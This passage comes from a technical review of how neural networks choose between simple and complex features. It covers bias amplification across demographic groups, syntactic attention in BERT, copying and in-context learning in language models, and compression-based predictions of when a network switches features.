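For example, if separate networks score 95% and 85% and a joint network scores 94% and 82%, then $k = 12/10 = 1.2$. A value above 1 means that joint training widened the gap.

They built their groups from the broad classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. A ResNet-18 easily told flowers from aquatic mammals but had trouble telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. They merged these two problems into one task, with both kinds of mammal in one class and the flowers and carnivores in the other. The network trained on this joint task eventually labelled every training image correctly, but it learned the hard group more slowly. On test images, the gap between the groups peaked after a few steps and then levelled off above the gap from separate training. The joint network was less accurate on average than the separately trained networks despite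 having twice as much data, so a shortage of data cannot explain the wider gap.

Across 30 such tasks, $k$ was $1.19 \pm 0.12$ for ResNet-18 and $0.84 \pm 0.04$ for LeNet, a much smaller convolutional network. If the ranges are standard errors, the ResNet-18 result is only about 1.6 standard errors above 1, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The simpler networks also had poor accuracy overall, so their gap may be smaller because they did badly on both groups.

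Some design choices also changed the result. For ResNet-18, $k$ peaked early in training and then settled slightly above 1, so stopping early made the disparity worse. Weight decay had almost no effect. A penalty on how sharply the output changes with the input lowered $k$ below 1 at every setting, including settings meant to favour simpler functions. If a preference for simplicity were the whole cause, those settings should have raised $k$.

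Bell and Sagun ranked pairs of CIFAR-100 classes by difficulty for several neural networks and a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. The rankings were positively correlated but could differ considerably between models. The distance between the average images of two classes explained almost none of the variation in difficulty ($R^2 = 0.058$). This measure could not identify the hard pairs before training, though another measure of the data might.

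They then trained a ResNet-18 to sort photographs of faces from the FairFace data set into nine age ranges. They grouped the faces by seven racial categories assigned by annotators, and gave each group the same size and the same distribution of ages. The network was least accurate on faces that annotators had labelled black. Joint training widened the gap between this group and five of the six others, but narrowed every gap between the white-labelled group and another group. Adding black-labelled faces until that group was about 1.6 times the size of the others reduced the disparity. Showing the existing black-labelled faces twice as often also reduced it, but by less.

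Dollar Street contains 23,724 photographs from homes around the world. The task was to classify the photographs into 138 categories, and the groups were quarters of the household income range. Joint training widened the gap between the poorest quarter and each of the others. It slightly narrowed the gaps between the richest quarter and the two in the middle. Bell and Sagun balanced the group sizes but could not give each group the same mix of categories, so an association between income and category could have contributed to these changes.

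Gradient starvation does not directly explain these results, because the update from each photograph depends on the network's confidence about that photograph. Learning to recognise flowers therefore does not weaken the signal from photographs of carnivores. The groups may instead compete for shared hidden units.

The gap may also widen without a preference for simple functions. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, reproduced this in linear models trained with squared error, using balanced groups and no spurious correlation. In one set of experiments, models with more parameters than training examples generally widened the gap, while smaller ones narrowed it. But making ResNet-18 wider brought $k$ down towards 1, so the effect of size seems to depend on the setting.

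Joint training can also help the harder group. Subramonian and colleagues trained a convolutional network on red and green digits, with 5% of the red labels and 25% of the green labels wrong. Networks trained separately on each colour had very different error rates, but the network trained on both did about equally well on each because it could apply what it learned from the red digits to the green ones.

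### Where the complex feature is lost

Tiwari and Shenoy studied what happens inside a network to a complex feature when a simple one is sufficient. Using the stacked images of digits and vehicles, they repeatedly froze a ResNet-50 during training and trained a linear classifier on each layer's output to identify the vehicle. The classifiers had some success with the early layers but much less with the later ones. The later layers therefore suppressed information about the vehicle that had been available to them. The network had not necessarily learned to recognise vehicles, though, because the early layers may simply pass on information from the pixels.

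Their remedy, the feature sieve, attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer of the main network. The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from that layer without changing the main network. At regular intervals, the method adjusts the main network's earlier layers until the auxiliary network can no longer tell the classes apart, which erases the features the auxiliary network was using. Between these adjustments, ordinary training continues. Erasing the digit made the vehicle easier to identify from the later layers.

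With the digits randomised, the sieve raised accuracy only slightly, from 58.1% with standard training to 62.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Shah and colleagues' GoogLeNet had done far better when trained on the photographs alone. The sieve worked much better on images of a red 0 or a green 1, raising accuracy from 57.0% to 99.5% with the colours randomised. In both tests, the researchers chose the settings using validation images in which only the complex feature was informative, which gave some guidance about which feature to favour.

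### Never represented, unused or learned late

A network that does not use a complex feature may never have represented it, may represent it but not use it, or may not have learned it yet. Measuring accuracy only once, at the end of training, cannot distinguish these cases.

If the network never represented the feature, a new final layer cannot recover it. Tsoy and Konstantinov's networks barely represented the feature. Even when a new final layer cannot recover the feature at all, the network may still contain some information about it in a form that a linear layer cannot extract.

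If the network represents the feature without using it, a new final layer can use it. Qiu and colleagues found that their networks had developed separate groups of neurons for the core and spurious features, so retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious group.

A delayed feature will still appear with further training. In the parity experiments by Qiu and colleagues, neurons for the complex core feature emerged gradually, while most neurons for the simple spurious feature kept their original role. The network therefore learned the core feature without forgetting the spurious one. With staircase functions, so called because the network learns their terms one by one, the network learned both features at the same time.

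More training may not correct a poor early solution. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that deep linear networks eventually discard such a solution, while ordinary nonlinear networks can remain stuck with it.

### Testing for crowding out

To test whether a simple feature crowds out a complex one, researchers can remove the simple feature, or make it uninformative, and check whether the network then learns the complex one better or faster. Everything else should stay the same, including the number of examples and the length of training. This comparison is needed because a network that relies on the simple feature might have failed to learn the complex one anyway. Shah and colleagues' networks show crowding out by this test, and researchers have run a version of it on BERT by suppressing syntactic attention early in training.

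Qiu and colleagues tested this effect with parities. As a control, they kept the spurious bits in the input but removed their correlation with the label, so the network and the input stayed the same size. The network learned the core feature sooner without the correlation. When the correlation was present, simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning substantially.

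Limited capacity could produce the same result. If a network is too small to represent both features, removing one leaves more room for the other, even if the training signal never faded. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the same network can learn both features, as it did in the parity experiments, or by making the network larger. Shah and colleagues' network with 2,000 hidden units still ignored the complex features, so limited capacity is an unlikely explanation there. When Bell and Sagun widened ResNet-18, the amplification almost disappeared, so capacity may explain part of their result, even though the standard-width network could fit every training image.

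## Competing strategies in a language model: syntactic attention in BERT

Most of the evidence for crowding out comes from data that researchers built to show it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) looked for competition between strategies in a language model that learned from ordinary text. The researchers trained BERT, Google's 2018 model, and tracked how it came to use syntactic attention to link grammatically related words. This strategy is reliable because grammar works the same way in new text as in training text. Much of the model's grammatical ability depended on this strategy, but briefly suppressing it at the start of training made the model learn slightly faster.

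### Measuring syntactic attention

BERT learns by masked language modelling. The training procedure hides 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Chen and colleagues trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, with 256 passages of 512 tokens per training step.

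The network has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. For every word $i$, a head $h$ divides a total weight of 1 among the words $j$ in the passage, and the weight $\alpha^{h}_{ij}$ sets how much information the head takes from word $j$. Some heads specialise during training. When "nests" is hidden in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may put most of its weight on the verb "builds" and another on the adjective "ugly".

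In a standard grammatical analysis, nearly every word has a parent, the word it depends on. "Ugly" depends on "nests", and "nests" depends on "builds". Chen and colleagues read each head's attention as a guess about these links. The guess for word $i$ is the word with the strongest attention to or from it:

$$g_h(i) = \arg\max_j\, \max\left(\alpha^{h}_{ij}, \alpha^{h}_{ji}\right).$$

The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) uses the most accurate attention head for each type of grammatical relation. It is the share of words whose parent these heads identify correctly, measured on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*.

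They tested grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with the ungrammatical "These patients do respect himself." The model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5. A second benchmark, GLUE, measures performance on a range of language tasks after some further training.

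### The order of events

In all three of Chen and colleagues' ordinary training runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS jumped at the start of this fall and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began its own sharp rise shortly afterwards, while the loss was still falling. The researchers dated each jump to the step $t$ where the slope of the curve $f$ increased most, which is where

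$$\left[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\right]-\left[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\right]$$

is largest for a fixed interval $\Delta$. All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look sudden, but the jumps remained when they used continuous scores, such as the average attention weight on the correct word.

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found the same sequence in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which predict the next word instead of a hidden one. The sequence does not prove that syntactic attention causes grammatical ability. Across 25 separately trained BERT models, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between UAS and BLiMP accuracy.

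### Promoting and suppressing it

To test for causation, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{masked}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \left(\max_h \alpha^{h}_{ij} + \max_h \alpha^{h}_{ji}\right).$$

Here $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $i$, according to an automatic parser. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically related words, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The maximum runs over all heads in the network, so moving a link to a different head does not avoid the penalty.

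They compared four versions after 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens (the paper's figure of 13 million appears to be a mistake). Each entry is the average of three runs, with its standard error.

| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
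| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |

Permanent suppression reduced grammatical accuracy, and the gap was wider at 300,000 steps, when the suppressed model scored 0.62 and the ordinary one 0.75. Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention necessary for grammatical ability. This slightly overstates the result, since 0.62 is still better than guessing, and they acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the grammar. There is similar evidence from trained models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying three attention heads in a Pythia model improved or maintained its accuracy on BLiMP sentences in which a word such as "what" corresponds to a gap later in the sentence.

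Promoting syntactic attention lowered the loss early in training but raised it later, and did not improve BLiMP accuracy at 100,000 steps. Syntactic attention may have displaced something useful, but the added loss term could also have raised the later loss directly, because throughout training it rewards attention to grammatical neighbours even when other words would be more informative. The fourth version is a fairer test of competition because after step 3,000 it trained on exactly the same loss as the ordinary model.

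### The alternative strategy

With syntactic attention suppressed, the loss fell sharply at about 6,000 steps, much earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues infer that the model had found an alternative strategy that normally competes with syntactic attention.

To identify the alternative strategy, they gave the model passages of different lengths with one word hidden. When syntactic attention was suppressed, the model's predictions improved first on the longest passages and later on progressively shorter ones. Its attention also depended less on how close together two words were. They conclude that the alternative strategy uses the general content of a long passage more than its local structure, somewhat like a model that ignores word order. They note that attention weights are an imperfect guide to what a network uses, so this description is tentative.

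They also varied the step at which they removed the penalty. When they removed it well before step 6,000, syntactic attention appeared earlier and rose more sharply than in ordinary training. Removing it during the transition to the alternative strategy produced the worst models on every measure. When they removed it after the transition, syntactic attention never jumped.

These experiments give clearer evidence that the alternative strategy blocks syntactic attention than that syntactic attention blocks the alternative. Ordinary BERT became much better at using long passages at about the time syntactic attention appeared, so syntactic attention may have delayed this ability but did not prevent it.

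The most successful release, at step 3,000, also came before the sharp fall in loss that marks the alternative strategy, so the improvement is hard to credit to a mature version of that strategy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model forms some associations between words faster under suppression, and that these later help it acquire syntactic attention. If so, the benefit came partly from preparing the model for syntactic attention, and not only from suppressing it.

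### How strong is the evidence for a cost?

Temporarily suppressing syntactic attention improved a realistic model, as expected if it crowds out other strategies, which suggests that syntactic attention has a drawback. The experiment resembles the removal test for crowding out, except that the researchers suppressed a strategy instead of changing the text. Aoyama and Wilcox report a different drawback. After specialised heads emerged, their models' predictions became worse at accounting for how long people take to read each word. Suppressing those heads during training reduced the decline. Switching off individual heads after training had mixed effects, so they attribute the decline to the way the heads changed later learning. However, a poor match with human reading times does not make a language model less accurate.

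The improvement in BERT was small. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.77 corresponds to a typical probability of 17.0% for the hidden token, and a loss of 1.75 to 17.4%. The paper marks this difference as statistically significant, but neither benchmark showed a significant gain. Chen and colleagues ran each version only three times. They chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, so the loss they report at that same step is biased toward showing an improvement.

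By 300,000 steps, the ordinary model and the one whose syntactic attention was briefly suppressed both had a loss of 1.55. Early syntactic attention therefore seems to have slowed training without lowering the model's eventual quality. The two models' predictions still differed more than those of two ordinary runs typically did, which suggests that the early suppression had a lasting effect on what the model learned.

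The evidence that syntactic attention is the *simple* strategy is weaker still. A strategy that people can interpret may still be complicated to carry out, so syntactic attention need not be simple just because it is interpretable. Parsing a sentence takes more than recognising its topic. Another argument rests on intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of points really fills, calculated from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Chen and colleagues measured it for the vectors BERT uses to summarise whole passages. It fell steeply just before syntactic attention appeared, then rose until grammatical ability began to improve.

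This dip describes the model's representations as a whole and may have little to do with how complex the attention strategy is. Other measures behaved differently. The size of the classifier's weights, for example, rose throughout training. More importantly, nobody measured the complexity of the alternative strategy. If the alternative does resemble a model that ignores word order, many measures would rank it as simpler than the attention strategy, and that ranking better fits the 6,000 steps it took to appear. The experiments are reasonable evidence that two useful strategies compete in BERT, but they do not show that the simpler one wins.

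### Copying as an early strategy

More recent studies have found other strategies that appear early in a language model's training and are later replaced. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models unfinished sentences that mention one person twice and another once. In one, Mary and John visit a store and John gives someone a drink, but the sentence stops just before the recipient's name. The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears once, but early in training the models chose "John" more often. At step 2,000, a 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, even though its loss on ordinary text was falling. Accuracy also dropped below chance in nine further runs that varied the random seed, the order of the data or the initial weights.

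A group of attention heads contributed to the error by copying the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of these heads with an average from sentences without a repeated name, the preference for the wrong name weakened. The models recovered as another head learned to lower the score of the repeated name. The share of this head's attention on the name's second mention rose from less than 1% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000.

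The researchers then copied the fully trained version of the suppressing head into the step-2,000 model, which raised that model's accuracy to 68.7%. Across three model sizes, copying the head closed between 35% and 68% of the gap between the early and final preferences for the correct name. The early model could therefore use the suppressing head but had not yet learned it.

All the models recovered to high accuracy, so copying did not block suppression. Dahiya and Blondin did not prevent copying during training, so it is unclear whether copying delayed suppression. Copying may have helped, since there is little to gain from suppressing a name until something else promotes it. Dahiya and Blondin mention this possibility but say they cannot explain why copying comes first.

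Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, did intervene during training, on a different task. Each prompt defines four word endings, two for size and two for number, and shows three of the four size-number combinations on made-up words. The model must supply the fourth. It can build the answer from the definitions or copy an ending from the closest example, which gives a wrong answer. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, the requested meaning overtook the closest example as the main influence on the answer between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens. Accuracy passed chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began to write the missing form unaided only at about 3.6 trillion.

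Yang and colleagues tested whether copying was crowding out the better strategy. In a partly trained model with 360 million parameters, they penalised the ten attention heads that most favoured the copied answer. Those heads' attention to the copied ending fell almost to zero, but the model still never produced the right form. A larger model did learn to produce it when trained on documents containing definitions of endings followed by prompts to produce them. In this case, the early strategy did not hold back the later one. However, the penalty began only after the model had learned to copy, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect from the earliest stages of training.

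Language models may begin learning grammar through something like copying. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tracked small models on five grammatical contrasts from BLiMP. The models reached 80% accuracy sooner on sentence pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text than on other pairs. As accuracy on the unseen phrases improved, attention to the relevant context became concentrated in a few heads. The researchers did not suppress the models' memory for phrases, so the order of learning alone does not show whether that memory delayed the more general ability or helped build it.

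### Rules and exceptions

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a simple strategy that is right most of the time. They asked 207 people to sort eight pictures of bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in three features, such as wing shape, each with two possible values. One feature gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, so a rule based on it alone was 75% accurate. For each participant, they also trained a network with 32 hidden units on the same sequence of 240 trials.

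When the bugs came in mixed order, people and networks both learned the rule first and applied it to the exceptions, where their accuracy fell below 50%. The networks passed 60% accuracy on the rule-following bugs after a median of 48 trials, but took 144 trials to do so on the exceptions, and five of the 63 networks never did. At the final test, 30.2% of the people were still using the rule alone. The simple strategy seems to have delayed the complete one for most learners.

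A second experiment tested whether a habit of using one feature was responsible. Before the main task, learners practised sorting other bugs by either a single feature or a combination of two. Networks that practised with one feature developed nearly one-dimensional internal representations. When the main task had no special ordering, these networks ended training with slightly lower accuracy on the exceptions (70.8%) than networks that had practised with two features (73.8%).

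Starting with simple examples helped people in the bug task, although Chen and colleagues had speculated that starting with simple data could encourage simplistic strategies and harm later performance. Rubruck and colleagues began with only rule-following bugs and gradually increased the share of exceptions to half. At the test, 65.3% of people followed the rule and its exceptions, compared with 44.4% after mixed training. Both groups saw each bug equally often overall.

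The networks also gained about 7 percentage points on the exceptions, but lost about 2 on the other bugs. Rubruck and colleagues propose that the later exceptions help learners recover features they had started to ignore. In mixed order, exceptions never made up more than a quarter of the trials, so learners had less reason to abandon the rule. Eight pictures are very different from a language model's training text, so Chen and colleagues could still be right about BERT.

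### Answering from the context or from memory

Language models can also complete a text using either associations stored in their parameters (in-weights learning) or information in the input (in-context learning). After "Alan", for example, a model could supply "Turing" from memory, or "Baker" because the document has already mentioned the mathematician Alan Baker.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analysed this competition in a transformer with two attention layers. In their analysis, in-weights learning needs one component and in-context learning needs three that work together. The single component forms first. Once it has fully formed, it reduces the average gradient for in-context learning to a fraction

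$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

of what it would otherwise be. Here $f_r$ is the share of queries about tokens too rare to memorise, and $f_v$ is the share of the remaining queries where the usual association gives the wrong answer. If both are 10%, the fraction is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, so in-context learning loses about four fifths of its gradient.

This is gradient starvation between two strategies, and it normally delays the later one. If both shares were zero, the gradient would almost vanish and the early strategy could block the later one. Repetition in the text increases the gradient for in-context learning, which is about three times as large if the relevant pair of tokens appears three times in a long context. The formula is exact only for a very large vocabulary and a complete in-weights solution, and the proof simplifies the transformer by fixing some of its weights.

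In-context learning can also come first and then fade, as it did in the transformers that ended with a hybrid of context and memory. Further experiments in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* explain how this happens. In-context learning and the hybrid strategy relied on the same second layer, and the switch between them happened in the first layer.

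The shared layer let the later strategy help the earlier one. Transformers learned slowly from data that only in-context learning could solve, but quickly if the researchers gave them the second layer of a transformer that had already converged to the hybrid strategy. But after the researchers trained the hybrid strategy to completion, in-context learning did not emerge, even on data where it normally would. They could also make in-context learning persist by including an exact copy of the query among the examples, which removed the hybrid strategy's advantage.

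*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains a similar sequence without competition between strategies. When a model trains on a fixed set of tasks, the solution that memorises those tasks contains both simple and complicated terms. The simple terms alone approximate the general solution, which works on new tasks. The model therefore passes close to the general solution as it builds the memorising one.

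A model's architecture also affects which strategy lasts. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary transformers with ones that grow by duplicating layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. In controlled tasks that allowed both in-context and in-weights learning, the grown and looped models kept higher in-context accuracy and had lower in-weights accuracy than an ordinary full-depth model. This may be because reusing early layers makes the strategy they support harder to displace.

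## How the amount of data changes which feature is used

The same learner can use a simple feature when it has few training examples and a complex one when it has many. Marty and colleagues explain this by treating training as data compression, and they use this account to predict how large the training set must be before a network changes features. They tested it with one spurious feature that was simpler than the reliable one and another that was more complex.

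### A code with two parts

Suppose a sender has a set of inputs with their labels, and a receiver has only the inputs. The sender can transmit a model that predicts labels from inputs, then use the model's predictions to transmit the labels. If the model gives the correct label probability $p$, an efficient code needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits to send that label. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best model is the one that makes the whole message, model and labels together, shortest.

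For $N$ examples, the expected length of the message is

$$L(p) + N\left[H + D(p)\right].$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $H$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains even for a perfect predictor, and $D(p)$ is the average number of excess bits per label caused by the model's errors. The term $NH$ is the same for every model, so only $L(p) + N D(p)$ affects which model is chosen.

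Now compare a simple model, with costs $L_s$ and $D_s$, to a complex one that takes more bits to describe but predicts better. The two messages are equally long when $L_s + N D_s = L_c + N D_c$, which gives the switching point

$$N^* = \frac{L_c - L_s}{D_s - D_c}.$$

If the simple model takes 200 bits to describe plus 0.20 extra bits per label, and the complex one takes 2,000 bits plus 0.02 extra bits per label, their totals are equal at $N^* = 1{,}800/0.18 = 10{,}000$ labels.

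| Training examples | Simple model, total bits | Complex model, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 2,020 |
| 10,000 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 100,000 | 20,200 | 4,000 |

With very little data, even the simple model may save fewer bits on the labels than the 200 needed to describe it. If two classes are equally common and the input fully determines the label, guessing wastes 1 bit per label but needs almost no model, so it gives the shorter message with fewer than 250 examples.

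The formula depends on how predictive a feature is, not on whether it is spurious. Suppose the core feature determines the label completely and a spurious one agrees with it 75% of the time. A model that uses only the spurious feature needs 0.81 more bits per label than one that uses the core feature. The difference falls to 0.29 bits at 95% agreement and 0.08 at 99%, so if the complexity of each model stays the same, the switching point at 99% is ten times as high as at 75%. At 100% there is no switching point. This fits the earlier finding that networks learn the complex half of stacked images well if the simple half sometimes disagrees with the label.

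In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird type in 95% of the 4,795 training images, so a learner that ignores the bird needs about 1,400 extra bits to encode the labels. On this account, a learner should use the background if recognising the bird takes over 1,400 bits more than recognising the background.

### Measuring a model's cost by how quickly it is learned

Applying the formula requires a value for $L(p)$. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and the length of a list of a network's weights depends on how precisely they are recorded. Marty and colleagues instead used prequential (short for "predictive sequential") coding, which *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) had applied to deep networks.

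In a prequential code, the sender never transmits the model. Sender and receiver start with identical copies of the learner, including its initial weights and training procedure. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's predictions. Both then train their copies on that label, and the sender encodes the second label using the updated predictions. The total length is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i),$$

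where $p_i$ is the network trained on the first $i-1$ examples. In practice, Marty and colleagues retrained the network only at certain data set sizes and used each version for a whole block of labels.

After the last label, the receiver can train the same final network as the sender, so the message has conveyed both the labels and the model. We estimate the model's share by subtracting the number of bits the labels would have needed if the final network had been available from the start. The remainder is the area between the learning curve and its final level on a graph of loss against training examples. If a network guesses the first 1,000 labels at 1 bit each, averages 0.5 bits on the next 2,000 and is then almost always right, the model's share is about 2,000 bits.

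The same rule would have a complexity of about 100 bits for a different learner that found it after 100 examples. Complexity in this sense is therefore the amount of data a particular learner needs to find the rule. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that a full description of the data would also have to include the learner, which could have much of the rule built in.

Pretraining is one way to build in part of a rule. Marty and colleagues suggest that it makes complex features easier to learn, so a pretrained network should switch to them with less data. Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained networks were much less sensitive to spurious features in stacked images than randomly initialized networks. They also note that randomly initialized networks do not learn to recognize the bird at all in the Waterbirds dataset.

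Prequential coding gives only a rough estimate of a model's length. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe that the message encodes only labels, not weights. They prove that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the bits left after the subtraction are, on average, an upper bound on the description length of its weights. That length is measured relative to the distribution of weights that the training procedure produces.

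The upper bound can be far too high if the network makes confident mistakes early on. In one of Blier and Ollivier's tests on CIFAR, the network predicted better than guessing after 1,000 examples, but it needed 5,000 to make up for the extra bits its early mistakes had added to the code. Blier and Ollivier reduced this problem by letting the code switch between models.

The result also depends on which loss we subtract. Suppose a network memorises 1,000 random two-class labels. Its final loss on those labels is near zero, so subtracting it leaves about 1,000 bits for the model. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) instead subtract the final network's loss on new examples. This leaves almost nothing, because the network has learned nothing that helps it predict new labels. Marty and colleagues also used the loss on unseen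 data, so their figures mostly reflect what a network has learned about a feature rather than what it has memorised.

### Colours, digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues modified Colored MNIST, a task of classifying digits as low (0–4) or high (5–9), to control how complex and how predictive each feature was. Each image came from one of two environments. Low digits were green and high digits red in the first, and the colours were reversed in the second.

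In the first scenario, three quarters of the images came from the first environment, so colour, the simple but spurious feature, predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit, the complex feature, always predicted it.

In the second scenario, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit was right only 85% of the time and using it alone left 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. They also replaced the last column of pixels with a watermark, one of 50 random patterns for each environment. The watermark alone didn't predict the label, but it identified the environment, which together with colour determined the label exactly. This spurious strategy was more complex than using the digit, because the network had to memorise which environment each of the 100 patterns belonged to.

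To predict the switching points, Marty and colleagues trained separate networks on images in which they had shuffled everything except one feature. They used these networks to estimate each feature's model cost and cost per label. They included partly trained versions of each network, because a network can learn rough digit shapes before it learns finer details. They then trained ordinary networks on different numbers of complete images. To find the dominant feature, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. All the networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

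In the first scenario, networks trained on few images relied mainly on colour, while those trained on more relied on the digit, so more data made them more robust. In the second, reliance on the digit peaked at an intermediate amount of data and then fell as the networks relied more on the watermark, so more data eventually made them less robust. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training set can act as regularisation. But the added images came from the same two environments, and the researchers expect more diverse environments to favour the reliable feature.

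The switching points also moved as the formula predicts. When colour was less predictive, networks needed less data to switch to the digit. In the second scenario, they needed less data to switch away from the digit when it was noisier, and more data to switch to the watermarks when there were more patterns to memorise. Across all configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

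### How strong is this evidence?

The predictions are less independent of the networks than the word "compression" suggests. Let $\ell(n)$ be the loss per label of a network trained on $n$ examples using only one feature, and assume that the loss falls steadily and is the same on the complete images. The version trained on $n$ examples has a model cost of $\int_0^n \ell(m)\,dm - n\,\ell(n)$, so using it to encode $N$ labels takes

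$$\int_0^n \ell(m)\,dm + (N-n)\,\ell(n)$$

bits. This is smallest at $n = N$, where it equals $\int_0^N \ell(m)\,dm$. The predicted feature is therefore the one with the smaller area under its learning curve up to $N$ examples. The experiment shows that we can predict the outcome of a competition between features from how quickly the same kind of network learns each one alone. It does not show that the network prefers features that are simple by some independent measure.

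A simpler rule might predict nearly as well. Perhaps a network uses whichever feature gives the lower loss at the current amount of data, regardless of the loss accumulated earlier. Suppose using colour gives a loss of 0.81 bits per label from the start, while using the digit gives 1 bit per label for the first 100 labels and 0.5 after that. The simpler rule predicts a switch at 100 examples, and the compression rule at about 160. Both predictions would rise and fall together as the researchers changed the features, so a high correlation with the observed switching points doesn't show which rule is right. The observed points were also close in absolute terms to the compression rule's predictions, which is better evidence for that rule, but Marty and colleagues did not test the simpler one.

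Gradient starvation is another possible explanation for the first scenario. Qiu and colleagues showed that once part of a network has learned a spurious feature that agrees with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, the gradient for the core feature falls to

$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

times what it would be without the correlation. This is 0.75 when $\lambda = 0.75$, 0.19 when $\lambda = 0.95$ and 0.04 when $\lambda = 0.99$. A more predictive spurious feature therefore delays the core feature even if description length plays no role. The calculation assumes that the rest of the network has not yet learned anything.

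Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their theory predicts an abrupt switch because it compares models that use entirely separate features. Their networks changed gradually and could use both features near the switching point. The images were partly artificial, and the networks were small because prequential coding requires training a new one for every point on the learning curve. Natural data sets often have many interacting, partly predictive features, so the best compressor might blend them without switching.

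### Other experiments that vary complexity

Qiu and colleagues varied the complexity of the spurious feature in stacked images where the core task was to tell cars from trucks. The spurious half showed the digits 0 and 1, the digits 7 and 9, or dresses and coats, in increasing order of difficulty, and agreed with the label 95% of the time. The harder spurious features reduced the network's final performance less. This agrees with the switching formula, since a more complex spurious feature leaves a smaller difference in model complexity for the data to offset.

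Other results from the same paper fit the compression account less well. With 20,000 training examples of the parity task, many runs never learned the core feature well, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. The account predicts one outcome for each training set size, so it can't explain differences between runs. The networks' tendency to retain the spurious feature after learning the core one also fits the account poorly. Information about the spurious feature faded only when its correlation with the label was weak (about 60%), so a network that "switches" may often have added the core feature while keeping the spurious one.

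*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) instead varied the complexity of the core feature, using a synthetic task with an adjustable decision boundary. A network of fixed size relied more on the spurious feature as the core boundary became more complex. At the same complexity, larger networks were more robust. The two-part code has no separate term for network size, but a larger network might learn the complex boundary from fewer examples, which would reduce the prequential code length.

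*Beyond Distribution Shift* defines a spurious feature as harmful to a model only if removing the feature's correlation with the label would make the task harder for that model. Marty and colleagues' second scenario suggests that whether a feature is harmful can depend on the amount of data, since the watermarks had little influence on networks trained on few images but dominated those trained on many.

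There is similar evidence from language models. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that two factors predict whether a fine-tuned model will use a feature: how easily a classifier can extract the feature from the pretrained model's representations, and how much evidence the training data provide for or against it.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested both factors in GPT-2. They rewarded the model for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had a target feature and negatively if it did not. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. They used description length to measure how hard each feature was to extract, and in some tasks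 the spurious feature was harder to extract than the target.

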